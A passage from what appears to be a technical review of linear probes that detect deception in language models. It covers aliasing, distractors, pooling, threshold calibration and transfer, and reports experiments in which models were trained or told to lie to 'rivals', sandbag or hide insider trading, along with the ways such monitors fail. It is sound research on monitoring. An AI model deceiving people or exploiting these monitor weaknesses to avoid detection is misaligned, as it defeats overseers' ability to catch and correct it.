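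### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

Suppose that deception raises a probe's score by some amount g > 0. Let C₀ be the crosstalk on a random honest example and C₁ the crosstalk on a random deceptive one. If crosstalk is independent of the label, these are independent draws from the same distribution. The deceptive example scores higher whenever g + C₁ > C₀, so, leaving ties aside,

AUROC = P(C₀ − C₁ < g).

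Exchanging the two draws doesn't change their joint distribution, so C₀ − C₁ is equally likely to be negative or positive. Because g is positive, the deceptive example scores higher in every pair where the difference is negative or zero. Those are at least half of all pairs, so AUROC is at least 0.5.

This holds for any distribution of crosstalk and any number of active features. Heavy crosstalk can lower AUROC towards 0.5 but never below it. A measured AUROC is an average over the pairs in a sample, so its expected value obeys the same bound, although a small sample can fall below 0.5 by chance. With 100 honest and 100 deceptive examples and no signal, the standard error is about 0.04, so chance could easily produce an AUROC of 0.45 but is very unlikely to produce 0.35.

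An AUROC near zero suggests a systematic cause. Either deception lowers the probe's score, or the new data contain a distractor that correlates with the label and outweighs the signal. A chance overlap between directions can also reverse the signal, but only weakly. In the earlier example of the assistant speaking as a pirate, it gave an AUROC of about 0.44. A high AUROC doesn't rule out a distractor, because a distractor can also raise it.

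Von Klinski and colleagues tested published deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B with a simple arithmetic question. The system prompt requires an answer in square brackets, and the user asks for 7 + 6. The correct answer comes in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so the false reply is always the one that follows the instruction. All but one of the probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. These probes seem to have learned to associate honesty with following instructions, because the two occur together in most training data.

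### The ally and rival game

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same problem in a game where every label is known exactly. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

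| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe fitted on these trials to predict the bit gets the same data as one fitted to predict the answer, so the two probes are identical. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against them must add up to 1.

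The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning that rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials predicted the secret bit on rival trials with an AUROC of 0.006, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs. The bit was therefore still linearly accessible, although the first result alone could suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B trained to play the game gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.023 for ally-fitted probes and 1.000 for probes fitted on both kinds of trial.

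The additive model suggests why the ranking reverses. Write the bit as t and the answer as a, each +1 or −1, and suppose that the activation contains p·t along one direction and q·a along a perpendicular one. On ally trials a = t, so the difference of means gives the two directions weights in the ratio p to q. On rival trials a = −t, and the score is proportional to

t(p² − q²).

The probe therefore ranks trials correctly by the bit where the model represents the bit more strongly than the answer, and ranks them in reverse where the answer is stronger. Training the probe on equal numbers of ally and rival trials cancels the answer's contribution and leaves only the bit's.

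If this is right, the ally-fitted probe should work until late in the network, where the model prepares its output. In one of Jayabahu's Gemma runs, it worked well in the middle layers, then scored 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The mixed probe scored 1.000 from layer 4 onwards. The explanation also predicts that the ally-fitted probe will not reverse if a model gives rivals the same answer whatever the bit is, because that answer only adds a constant. Two models learned to do this, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. However, Jayabahu did not measure p and q, and the experiments do not establish which feature a reversed probe follows.

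The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers. Extra data alone is unlikely to explain the difference in AUROC, because estimation error pulls AUROC towards 0.5, not towards 0. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a stored copy of the input.

A second version of the game tested this by making the model compare two quantities to work out the bit. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model was following an instruction to deceive, and in a repeat run it lied on only 55% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on 73%. Three attempts to train models by reward on this version failed.

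The probes also predict the bit, not whether the model is lying about it, so a monitor would have to compare the prediction with the model's answer to detect a lie. Its developers would need labelled examples of deception to fit a mixed probe. Jayabahu also cites other studies in which deception probes performed below chance, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused those results.

### Refitting a probe for each condition

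Researchers who compare prompts or models often fit a new probe for each one. Under aliasing, the differences between the resulting scores may come from the probes rather than the prompts or models. Jayabahu wrote fifteen versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen. Probes refitted on the ally trials of each version scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which could be mistaken for evidence that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

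For the version with the largest gap, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Validation on compliant examples therefore can't show which of two probes will work on deceptive examples.

A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. Frozen probes fitted on the game where the bit was stated scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores is more informative, because agreement between them suggests that neither the representation nor the fitted direction has changed much.

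### When the label is an instruction

Many deception probes learn from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. If the model obeys both, the instruction and the lie are aliased. Jayabahu gives the rate at which the two labels agree, for equal numbers of each instruction on trials where the deceptive one asks for a lie:

agreement = ½[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one].

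Gemma-2-9B lied on none of the honest trials and all of the deceptive ones, so agreement was 1. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% and 68.8%, so agreement was 0.785. When researchers fit a difference of means to a label that agrees with a distractor at rate γ, the distractor keeps 2γ − 1 of the weight it would have if the two always agreed. At 0.95 agreement, it still keeps 90%. At that rate, collecting 25 examples in which the two labels disagree would take about 500 trials.

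The Pluto recipe uses the same probed words in both classes, so the instruction label agrees exactly half the time with whether those words are false. The probe therefore can't learn to detect false words, but nothing in the data distinguishes intending to deceive from having been told to deceive.

Jayabahu tested whether probes trained on instruction pairs could tell when a model obeyed an instruction to lie. Only two of five held-out wordings had enough examples of both obedience and disobedience. The final-layer AUROCs for those two were 0.607 and 0.080, so the sign of the relationship changed with the wording. According to Jayabahu, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70.6% of the variance in probe AUROC on a fixed test set to the choice of instruction pair.

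*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception to classify the type of deception did no better than chance on spontaneous deception. Aliasing could produce this asymmetry. A probe trained on instructed deception can rely on the instruction as a cue, which is absent from spontaneous deception, whereas a probe trained on spontaneous deception can't learn to depend on it. Removing the direction that separates the two settings also brought their deception directions closer together.

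Von Klinski and colleagues broke the link between truth and obedience by changing the training data. They took a probe's training set of true and false statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and added questions with an instruction such as "No matter the question, always answer with No". They included each question once with the correct answer, which always disobeyed the instruction, and once with the incorrect answer, which obeyed it, and labelled both by correctness.

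With these additions, AUROC on the square-bracket test rose from 0.105 to 1.000. The new examples were meant to produce that improvement, so the result of a different test is more persuasive. When true and false replies shared a system prompt that told the model to play a character such as a flat-earther, AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976. The full probe also used a third topic, chemical symbols, but a version without it did equally well, so the disobedient answers seem to account for the improvement.

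### Choosing a subspace

Instead of changing the examples, researchers can restrict the directions that a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars did this by searching for the 8 to 15 principal components that brought their role-play probe close to probes trained on each of the three new datasets. At each step, they added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled data from the new domain, and they stopped when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They measured the result on examples that the search had not used.

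Using fewer dimensions didn't by itself produce the benefit. Keeping the same number of highest-variance components worked as well on the easiest dataset but far worse on the other two. Keeping the components with the most weight in the original probe was no better than using the whole activation. Even when Yoo and Skapars chose the components with the most weight in a probe trained on sandbagging, then refitted the weights on role-play, the new probe scored below chance on sandbagging.

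Aliasing explains why the search needed labels from the new domain. If a distractor agrees with deception throughout the role-play data, we can't tell from those data that its weight should be zero. New labels supply that information, as rival trials do in Jayabahu's game. Yoo and Skapars' other method used general knowledge about deception instead, by having a language model rate descriptions of the components.

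Only five components appeared in more than one of the three sets the search selected. This suggests that the search mostly found components specific to each new dataset. Someone with labels from only one new domain can't count on the chosen components working in another.

### Persona coordinates

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built a subspace from characters instead of deception datasets. They told Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, including a fact checker and a whistleblower. Each character answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward information, such as known problems in a project handover. They averaged each character's activations into one vector and used the principal components of these vectors as the subspace's axes.

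The first component separated honest characters from deceptive ones. Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on only the first three coordinates of each example in the ordinary datasets. Five of these datasets covered deception and five covered sycophancy, with separate characters for sycophancy. For most pairs of different training and test datasets, these probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the whole activation. Some had a lower AUROC when tested on the dataset they were trained on, as one would expect if the coordinates exclude cues specific to a dataset.

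Both methods restrict the probe to a few directions. Yoo and Skapars' search can find directions specific to the new domain, but it needs labels from that domain. Persona coordinates don't need those labels, and a probe with only three coordinates has little room to overfit. However, these coordinates can only help if deception in the new domain resembles a deceptive character. The two studies used different models and mostly different datasets, so their results don't show which method works better.

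Persona coordinates can also introduce a new correlate of deception, distance from the model's default assistant character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes research on 275 roles in which the first principal component tracked this distance. In Mahadik and Skapars' data, the default assistant lay close to the honest characters, so their first component could partly measure distance from the assistant too. If so, it would flag honest role-play as deceptive and miss lies told in the assistant's usual voice. The honest characters partly guard against this because they also differ from the default, but a better test would include honest characters as far from the assistant as the deceptive ones.

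### Too few examples for the number of dimensions

The number of training examples limits a probe even when its labels are perfect. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, calculate how far a fitted direction strays from the best one. For a difference of means, with n examples split equally between the classes and crosstalk spread evenly over all directions, the cosine between the two is approximately

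α/√(α² + d/n).

Here α is half the gap between the class averages, divided by the standard deviation of the crosstalk. The d/n term appears because each dimension adds some error to the estimated means. In the crosstalk model, α = x_D/(2σ), and the formula reproduces the cosines of 0.78 and 0.53 given earlier for 612 unmatched replies.

If researchers also estimate the covariance and invert it without regularisation, the cosine shrinks by a further factor of √(1 − d/n). With fewer examples than dimensions (n < d), the estimated covariance has no inverse. The following predictions are for d = 4,096, 400 active features and deception at full strength, where the best possible recall at a 1% false positive rate is 81%.

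| Training examples n | Cosine, difference of means | Recall, difference of means | Recall, covariance without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 0.31 | 9% | No inverse |
| 612 | 0.53 | 26% | No inverse |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 52% | No inverse |
| 5,000 | 0.87 | 68% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 74% | 48% |

The first row corresponds to Yoo and Skapars' training set, whose 59 honest and 172 deceptive examples are equivalent to about 176 balanced ones by this formula. Estimation error, as well as distractors, may therefore have hurt their full probe, although the loss is probably smaller than the formula predicts if real crosstalk lies mostly in a few directions.

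Regularisation reduces the error by adding λ to every diagonal entry of the estimated covariance Σ̂:

w ∝ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(difference of means).

A very large regularisation strength λ produces the plain difference of means, while a very small one fits the probe to cancel every apparent distractor in the sample, including accidental ones. When crosstalk is even, large values are best because there is nothing to cancel. In Dobriban and Wager's simulation of 500 examples in 500 dimensions, with strong correlations between neighbouring dimensions, light regularisation worked well and using none worked badly. The best λ therefore depends on how uneven the crosstalk is, and researchers usually have to choose it with held-out data.

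A penalty on weight size can't resolve aliasing, where two features both match the label in the training data. The smallest weights that fit the data use both features in proportion to their strengths, and this mixture fails on rival trials, where the two features predict different labels.

High training accuracy is also uninformative when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate 612 examples under almost any labels, even random ones. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers given only prompt length or special tokens. If a classifier given only prompt length does as well as the probe, the training pairs need rewriting.

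*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how sample size affects probes that detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction, mostly in Gemma-3-27B-IT. When the training examples were of the same kind as the test examples, the probes achieved half the possible gain in AUROC after 7 to 17 examples for all three concepts. The formula above predicts about 9 examples with 100 active features and about 150 with 400. The comparison is rough because the model and the type of probe differ, but it suggests that these signals were fairly strong.

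When several kinds of example were mixed together, a probe typically needed 22 examples to reach half the gain for the first two concepts and 164 for instruction-following. Training on one kind of instruction-following example, such as unjustified refusals, did little to help a probe with another, such as contradicting a document. Deception also takes many forms, so a developer will probably need examples of each. Checkervarty suggests measuring how well a probe trained on one kind ranks the others. If that AUROC averages T over K kinds, the mixed set needs roughly 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind, usually to within a factor of two or three. With sixteen kinds of deception and T = 0.8, the mixed set would need about 7 times as many.

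### Building the contrasts

The procedure below produces a training set for detecting lies about facts the model has learned. It independently varies the instruction, the role, the topic, the output symbol and whether the reply is true.

1. Choose yes-or-no questions that the model reliably answers correctly, with equal numbers of each answer. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five ordinary replies to each question and checked that they were consistent.

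2. Write a true and a false reply to every question, and place each one under an instruction to tell the truth and an instruction to lie. The label depends only on the reply.

| Reply | Instruction | Obeys the instruction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Tell the truth | Yes | Honest |
| False | Tell the truth | No | Deceptive |
| True | Lie | No | Honest |
| False | Lie | Yes | Deceptive |

Half the examples in each class obey, so obedience no longer predicts the label. Researchers have to insert the replies in the second and third rows because models rarely disobey such instructions. In von Klinski and colleagues' experiments, most published probes worked well on inserted replies under an ordinary assistant prompt, so insertion is probably not a serious problem in itself. Still, a test set should contain lies that the model wrote.

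3. Repeat all four rows for the default assistant and for several characters. Every character should appear equally often with true and false replies, including villains who tell the truth.

4. Use every topic in every combination. Checkervarty's paired datasets attach both replies to the same user message, so a probe that responds only to the topic scores at chance.

5. Redraw the output code for each question, as Jayabahu did with letters, and read the activation after the reply has ended. A true reply should be as likely as a false one to contain any given letter.

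6. Calculate how often each factor agrees with the label. It should be half the time for everything except the truth of the reply. Check length and wording in the same way, since true and false replies often differ in both.

7. Keep whole questions, wordings, characters and topics out of training, and test on those. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a final-layer AUROC of 0.736 dropped to 0.365 when the test set contained only new trials and new wordings, although the smaller training set may have contributed.

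8. Test the probe on sets in which one factor is the reverse of what honest replies usually have, such as true replies that all disobey. An AUROC reliably below 0.5 identifies that factor as a likely distractor, and the training set then needs more examples that reverse it.

The last test covers only factors that someone has thought of. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe from Cooney and colleagues scored at least 0.99 on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known distractors, but it scored 0.171 when true and false replies appeared under the same character's prompt.

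## Setting a threshold for long inputs and rare deception

A probe gives one score per token, but a monitor needs one verdict per reply, conversation or task. Combining the scores is called pooling, and different pooling methods lead to very different errors on long inputs. Deception is also likely to be rare, so a false positive rate that looks low can produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

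### Four ways to pool scores

Scoring only the last token gives the single-token error rates calculated earlier, but it works only if the model has carried the evidence to that token. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests, the replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer. On new maths questions, the best last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.879, against 0.825 for the best probe that averaged over tokens. On conversations labelled by how much harm could follow, where the evidence is spread through the text, averaging had the higher AUROC, 0.774 against 0.687. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also found that last-token probes consistently did poorly on this second task in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

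Mean pooling averages the scores of all n tokens. Because an inner product is linear, this is the same as scoring the average activation:

(1/n) Σ w·aⱼ = w·[(1/n) Σ aⱼ].

Mean pooling bundles n token activations into one vector and discards the information about which token held the signal. Suppose b of the n tokens carry deception with strength x_D, and crosstalk is independent across tokens with standard deviation σ. After pooling, the signal is (b/n)x_D and the crosstalk has standard deviation σ/√n, so their ratio is b·x_D/(σ√n). For one deceptive token among 200, this ratio is about 14 times smaller than for that token alone.

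Taking the maximum over tokens keeps the signal at full strength, but an honest reply's score is then the largest of its n crosstalk values. To keep the false positive rate at 1% per reply, the threshold has to rise from 2.33σ for one token to 3.89σ for 200. The table shows the crosstalk model's predicted recall at that rate, with deception at full strength and d = 4,096.

| Deceptive tokens out of 200 | Mean, k = 400 | Maximum, k = 400 | Mean, k = 1,600 | Maximum, k = 1,600 |
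|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 47% | 94% | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 43% |
| 200 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 89% |

The maximum is better for a brief signal that stands out from the crosstalk, and the mean is better for a weak signal that lasts. A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. If the ten deceptive tokens in the second row are consecutive, using ten-token windows would catch about 88% of such replies even with 1,600 active features.

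Windows also help prevent false alarms caused by single words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes for dangerous biology and chemistry requests raised false alarms when harmless questions contained technical terms. They averaged scores over 16-token windows and took the mean of the eight highest window averages, so one word could no longer decide the result. They also penalised uneven scores on harmless training examples. At a 1% false positive rate, recall rose by about 36% relative to strong existing probes.

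Attention pooling learns a second vector q and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·aⱼ). The score is the weighted average of the w·aⱼ. If q·a is higher by c at the one deceptive token than at all the others, that token's share of the weight is

e^c / (e^c + n − 1).

With c = 5, the share is 43% for 200 tokens, 7% for 2,000 and 0.015% for a million. Attention pooling can therefore find a brief signal in a short text and lose the same signal in a long one. (Attention probes may also help with binding, which is a separate matter.)

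The probe should be trained with the same pooling it will use to score texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token and then scored texts by their highest-scoring token. Scoring by the highest token was worse than scoring by the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. By contrast, *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained a small network to detect hallucinations from the maximum of each learned feature over all tokens. This network beat mean pooling on all twelve combinations of model and dataset.

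### False alarms over many tokens

If each token of an honest reply has probability p of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 100 active features and a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate per token, p, is about 0.07%. The false positive rate for a whole reply is then about 13% at 200 tokens and 75% at 2,000. A threshold that suits short replies will therefore be too low for long ones, even if the text is otherwise similar.

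Neighbouring tokens share a topic, a speaker and a style, so their crosstalk is not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold under any form of dependence. If each of n tokens has probability p of exceeding the threshold, the probability that at least one does is at least p and at most np, or 1 if np exceeds 1. It equals p when all the tokens exceed the threshold together, and np when no two ever do.

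In an intermediate case, where the crosstalk at any two tokens has a correlation of 0.5, the false positive rate is about 5% for 200 tokens and 15% for 2,000. The false alarms also become concentrated in texts with high shared crosstalk, such as an essay that discusses lying throughout.

When crosstalk is correlated across tokens, taking the maximum score gives fewer false alarms, but mean pooling detects less deception because averaging can't remove crosstalk that all the tokens share. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.71σ, however long the text is. If 100 features are active and 20 of a reply's 200 tokens are deceptive, mean pooling would catch nearly all such replies if tokens were independent, but only about 8% with this correlation. Taking the maximum would still catch more than 99%.

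The same formula applies whenever a monitor has several chances to raise an alarm on one task. Gao's example is an agent that attempts a task ten times. A 5% false positive rate per attempt becomes 40% per task if the attempts are independent.

### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested these effects on a much larger scale in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used only short prompts to train most of the probes and to set the thresholds. For the long tests, they surrounded short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

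| Pooling | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False positives on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average, linear probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

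The mean and the maximum fail as the algebra predicts. A short request barely changes the mean over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, while the highest moving average detects the request but also picks up more accidental high scores. The attention result also fits the calculation above, although the last three probes are not linear because they first pass each activation through a small neural network.

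The false positive rate on long harmless prompts is lower than it would be if stretches of text were independent. On short harmless prompts, the highest moving average had a false positive rate of 1.01%. If those prompts had at most 10,000 tokens, as the short attacks did, the long ones were at least 90 times longer, and independence would predict a rate of at least 60%. The reported rate was 13.6%, the same as the chance of at least one false alarm in about 14 independent short prompts. Correlation between tokens could explain the lower rate, but so could the type of text added, since ordinary code may rarely score high on this probe.

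Training on long prompts solved most of the problem for attention pooling but took 22 times as much compute. Taking the maximum over windows gave similar results on long prompts without the extra compute. These probes detect harmful requests, but the dilution and the accumulation of false alarms would also affect a deception probe because they come from pooling.

### When deception is rare

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common deception is, unlike AUROC and recall. Suppose 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe has 81% recall and a 1% false positive rate, as the crosstalk model predicts for 400 active features. Among a million replies, 1,000 are deceptive, and the probe catches 810 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones, so 810 of its 10,800 alarms are correct, or 7.5%. If 1 reply in 10,000 is deceptive, the share falls to 0.8%.

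In general,

correct alarms : false alarms = (deceptive : honest) × (recall : false positive rate).

If 1 reply in 1,000 is deceptive, half the alarms will be correct when recall is about 1,000 times the false positive rate. The same probe could reach that ratio only at a higher threshold, where its false positive rate is 0.045% and its recall is 45%.

Whether 7.5% is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking more than twelve honest replies for every deceptive one would make a product hard to use, but sending every flagged reply to a second, more expensive check might be worthwhile. McKenzie and colleagues draw this distinction for their best probe, which caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

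### Comparing predicted and reported recall

In the crosstalk model, both classes have normal scores with equal spread, so AUROC alone determines recall at any false positive rate f:

recall = Φ(√2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(f)).

Bajwa and Poesio report both measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which allows a direct check. Their deception test had 27 pairs of replies from scenarios such as a salesperson describing a T-shirt, and 371 pairs from role-play scenarios. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a second check, using AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications. An automated judge compared what each agent told the user with the record of what it had done. The table gives recall at a nominal 1% false positive rate.

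| Test | AUROC | Predicted recall | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception, logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception, difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception, logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 6.8% | 7.5% |
| Bajwa and Poesio, high stakes, logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 10% | 5.1% |
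| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy, difference of means, mean | 0.802 | 13% | 1.8% |
| Bajwa and Poesio, sycophancy, difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 25% | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 0.979 | 71% | 18.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, any of three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 46% | 17.9% |

The formula predicts recall quite well for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, but this is weak support for the crosstalk model, because most plausible distributions give a recall of a few per cent when AUROC is this low. The 1% threshold also depends on only about four of the 398 honest replies. On the other two behaviours, reported recall was below the prediction for nine of the ten probes.

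Recall below the prediction means that the highest honest scores are higher than the AUROC suggests. Either honest scores are more spread out than deceptive ones, or a small group of honest examples scores unusually high. In the sycophancy data, such a group could be the honest replies that agree with a user who is right. Bajwa and Poesio did not test whether their probes were partly detecting agreement. If they were, these replies would score about as high as sycophantic ones, and any threshold high enough to remove the false alarms would also miss most of the sycophancy.

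There is a standard formula for normal scores with unequal spreads, given in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018):

recall = Φ(μ + r·Φ⁻¹(f)), AUROC = Φ(μ/√(1 + r²)).

Here μ is the gap between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of the deceptive scores, and r is the standard deviation of the honest scores divided by that of the deceptive ones. Plotting Φ⁻¹(recall) against Φ⁻¹(f) for many thresholds gives a straight line with slope r if the scores are normal. Random crosstalk at a single token should give a slope of 1. A steeper line means honest scores vary more than deceptive ones, and a bend means at least one distribution isn't normal.

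Zhang and colleagues' results need more care because they report recall per transcript but the false positive rate per neutral turn, and the agents took about 16 turns per task. They replayed the agents' transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and gave each transcript the score of its highest-scoring token. The test contained 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without. At false positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5% per neutral turn, recall was 18.9%, 56.8% and 100%.

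If turns were independent, a 1% false alarm rate per turn would give a rate of about 15% per transcript. The AUROC of 0.979 on the 295 test transcripts rules this out, because it means that the probe misranks only 2.1% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive transcript. Any honest transcript above the 1% threshold outranks the 81.1% of deceptive transcripts below it, so at most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6%, of honest transcripts can be above the threshold. Either the false alarms are concentrated in a few transcripts, or the turns used to set the threshold score higher than the test turns.

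Even at a 1% false positive rate per transcript, the equal-spread formula predicts 71% recall, compared with the reported 18.9%. If we assume for simplicity that the rates per transcript equal those per turn, an r of 3.9 fits the recall at 1% and predicts 57% at 2% and 96% at 5%, close to the reported figures. For r to be that high, the scores of honest transcripts would have to vary almost four times as much as those of deceptive ones. Random crosstalk would have the opposite effect, because the maximum of many random values varies less than a single value does. The larger spread suggests that distractors raise the scores of particular honest transcripts, though 37 positive examples are too few to be confident about the exact ratio.

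The activations in this test came from a model reading another model's transcript, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect deception in the model doing the deceiving.

### Calibrating a threshold in a new domain

A threshold set in one domain often fails in another, even when the probe still ranks examples well there. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained probes in 20 domains to detect whether a model complied with a request, and tested each one in the other 19. Average AUROC fell only slightly in the other domains, from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold set for 5% false positives gave a median false positive rate of 7% in other domains, and at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. We would expect this if distractors shifted all the scores in a domain.

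*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that a threshold set to flag 5% of one set of harmless prompts flagged 27% to 31% of another. A threshold set on half of the second set flagged about 5% of the other half. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) exceeded their 5% target on real users' prompts when the threshold was set on a curated collection. Thresholds set on real traffic from one source worked better on real traffic from another, though not perfectly.

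Changing the threshold doesn't help if the probe ranks lies and honest replies poorly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a logistic regression probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at a fixed threshold. The probe caught 99% of lies in a game where the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, but none where the model denied knowing hazardous information. AUROC was 0.84 in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so lowering the threshold in the second would flag honest replies before most of the lies.

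The following procedure combines these results with Gao's method for choosing a threshold.

1. Decide what one alarm covers, such as a reply, a conversation or a task with all its retries. Count false positives and recall in that same unit.

2. Fix the probe, the layer and the pooling before looking at the calibration data.

3. Collect honest examples from the new domain, with the lengths and formats expected in use. They should be independent, so ten replies to one prompt count as one example. Unlabelled traffic can serve if deception is much rarer than the target false positive rate. If deception is about as common as the target rate, deceptive replies could fill much of the top of the list and push the threshold too high, so someone should review the highest-scoring examples.

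4. Score each example as a whole and sort the scores. Set the threshold at the r-th highest of the m scores, and raise an alarm only above it. For 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is at most α, choose the largest r for which m independent trials with success probability α would give fewer than r successes at most 5% of the time. Even r = 1, which uses the highest honest score, requires

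m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α).

At that confidence, a 5% target requires at least 59 examples, a 1% target requires 299, and a 0.1% target requires 2,995.

5. Check the false positive rate on a second honest sample, separately for short and long inputs and for each common type of text. If it rises with length, use different thresholds for different lengths or switch to windows.

6. Measure recall at the chosen threshold on deceptive examples from the domain. If recall is too low, the probe or its pooling has to change.

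7. Estimate how common deception is, and calculate the number of alarms and the share that would be correct.

8. Repeat the calibration whenever the model, the system prompt or the kind of traffic changes.

The second sample in step 5 is necessary because the guarantee in step 4 holds only if new examples come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Gao calibrated a probe that predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. With 100 honest cases, the method gave 95% confidence that the false positive rate was below 10%. On the test set, the probe flagged 14 of 75 honest cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate that high would have been about 0.2%.

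## Testing on new kinds of deception and harmful intent

Deception probes usually score well on new examples of the kind of deception in their training data. Published AUROCs on other kinds range from nearly 1 to about 0.12. The AUROC alone rarely shows why a probe failed, because crosstalk, a distractor or bad labels can each produce the same value.

### Tests across datasets

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on unfinished facts like the Pluto example and tested it on longer scenarios with Llama 3.3 70B. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has acted on an inside tip, and its boss asks whether it had inside information. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports AUROCs above 0.96 on this test and others, such as sandbagging. The probe generalized to these tests even though its training data contained nothing about trading or sandbagging.

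The same recipe did much worse on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. It scored 0.984 when the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. The recipe scored 0.374 on MASK known facts, where an assigned role pressures the model to lie about something it knows. Both the model and its replies differ from those in the original tests, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

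*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* then trained a separate probe for each of sixteen types of deception and tested all of them on artificial datasets, one per type. The matching probe ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the general probe on 12. Matching probes were almost perfect for evasion (0.999), hoaxes (0.993) and forgery (0.989), but several other probes also did well on those datasets. The scores of six probes correlated with one another at 0.84 or higher, so the sixteen prompts produced fewer than sixteen separate directions.

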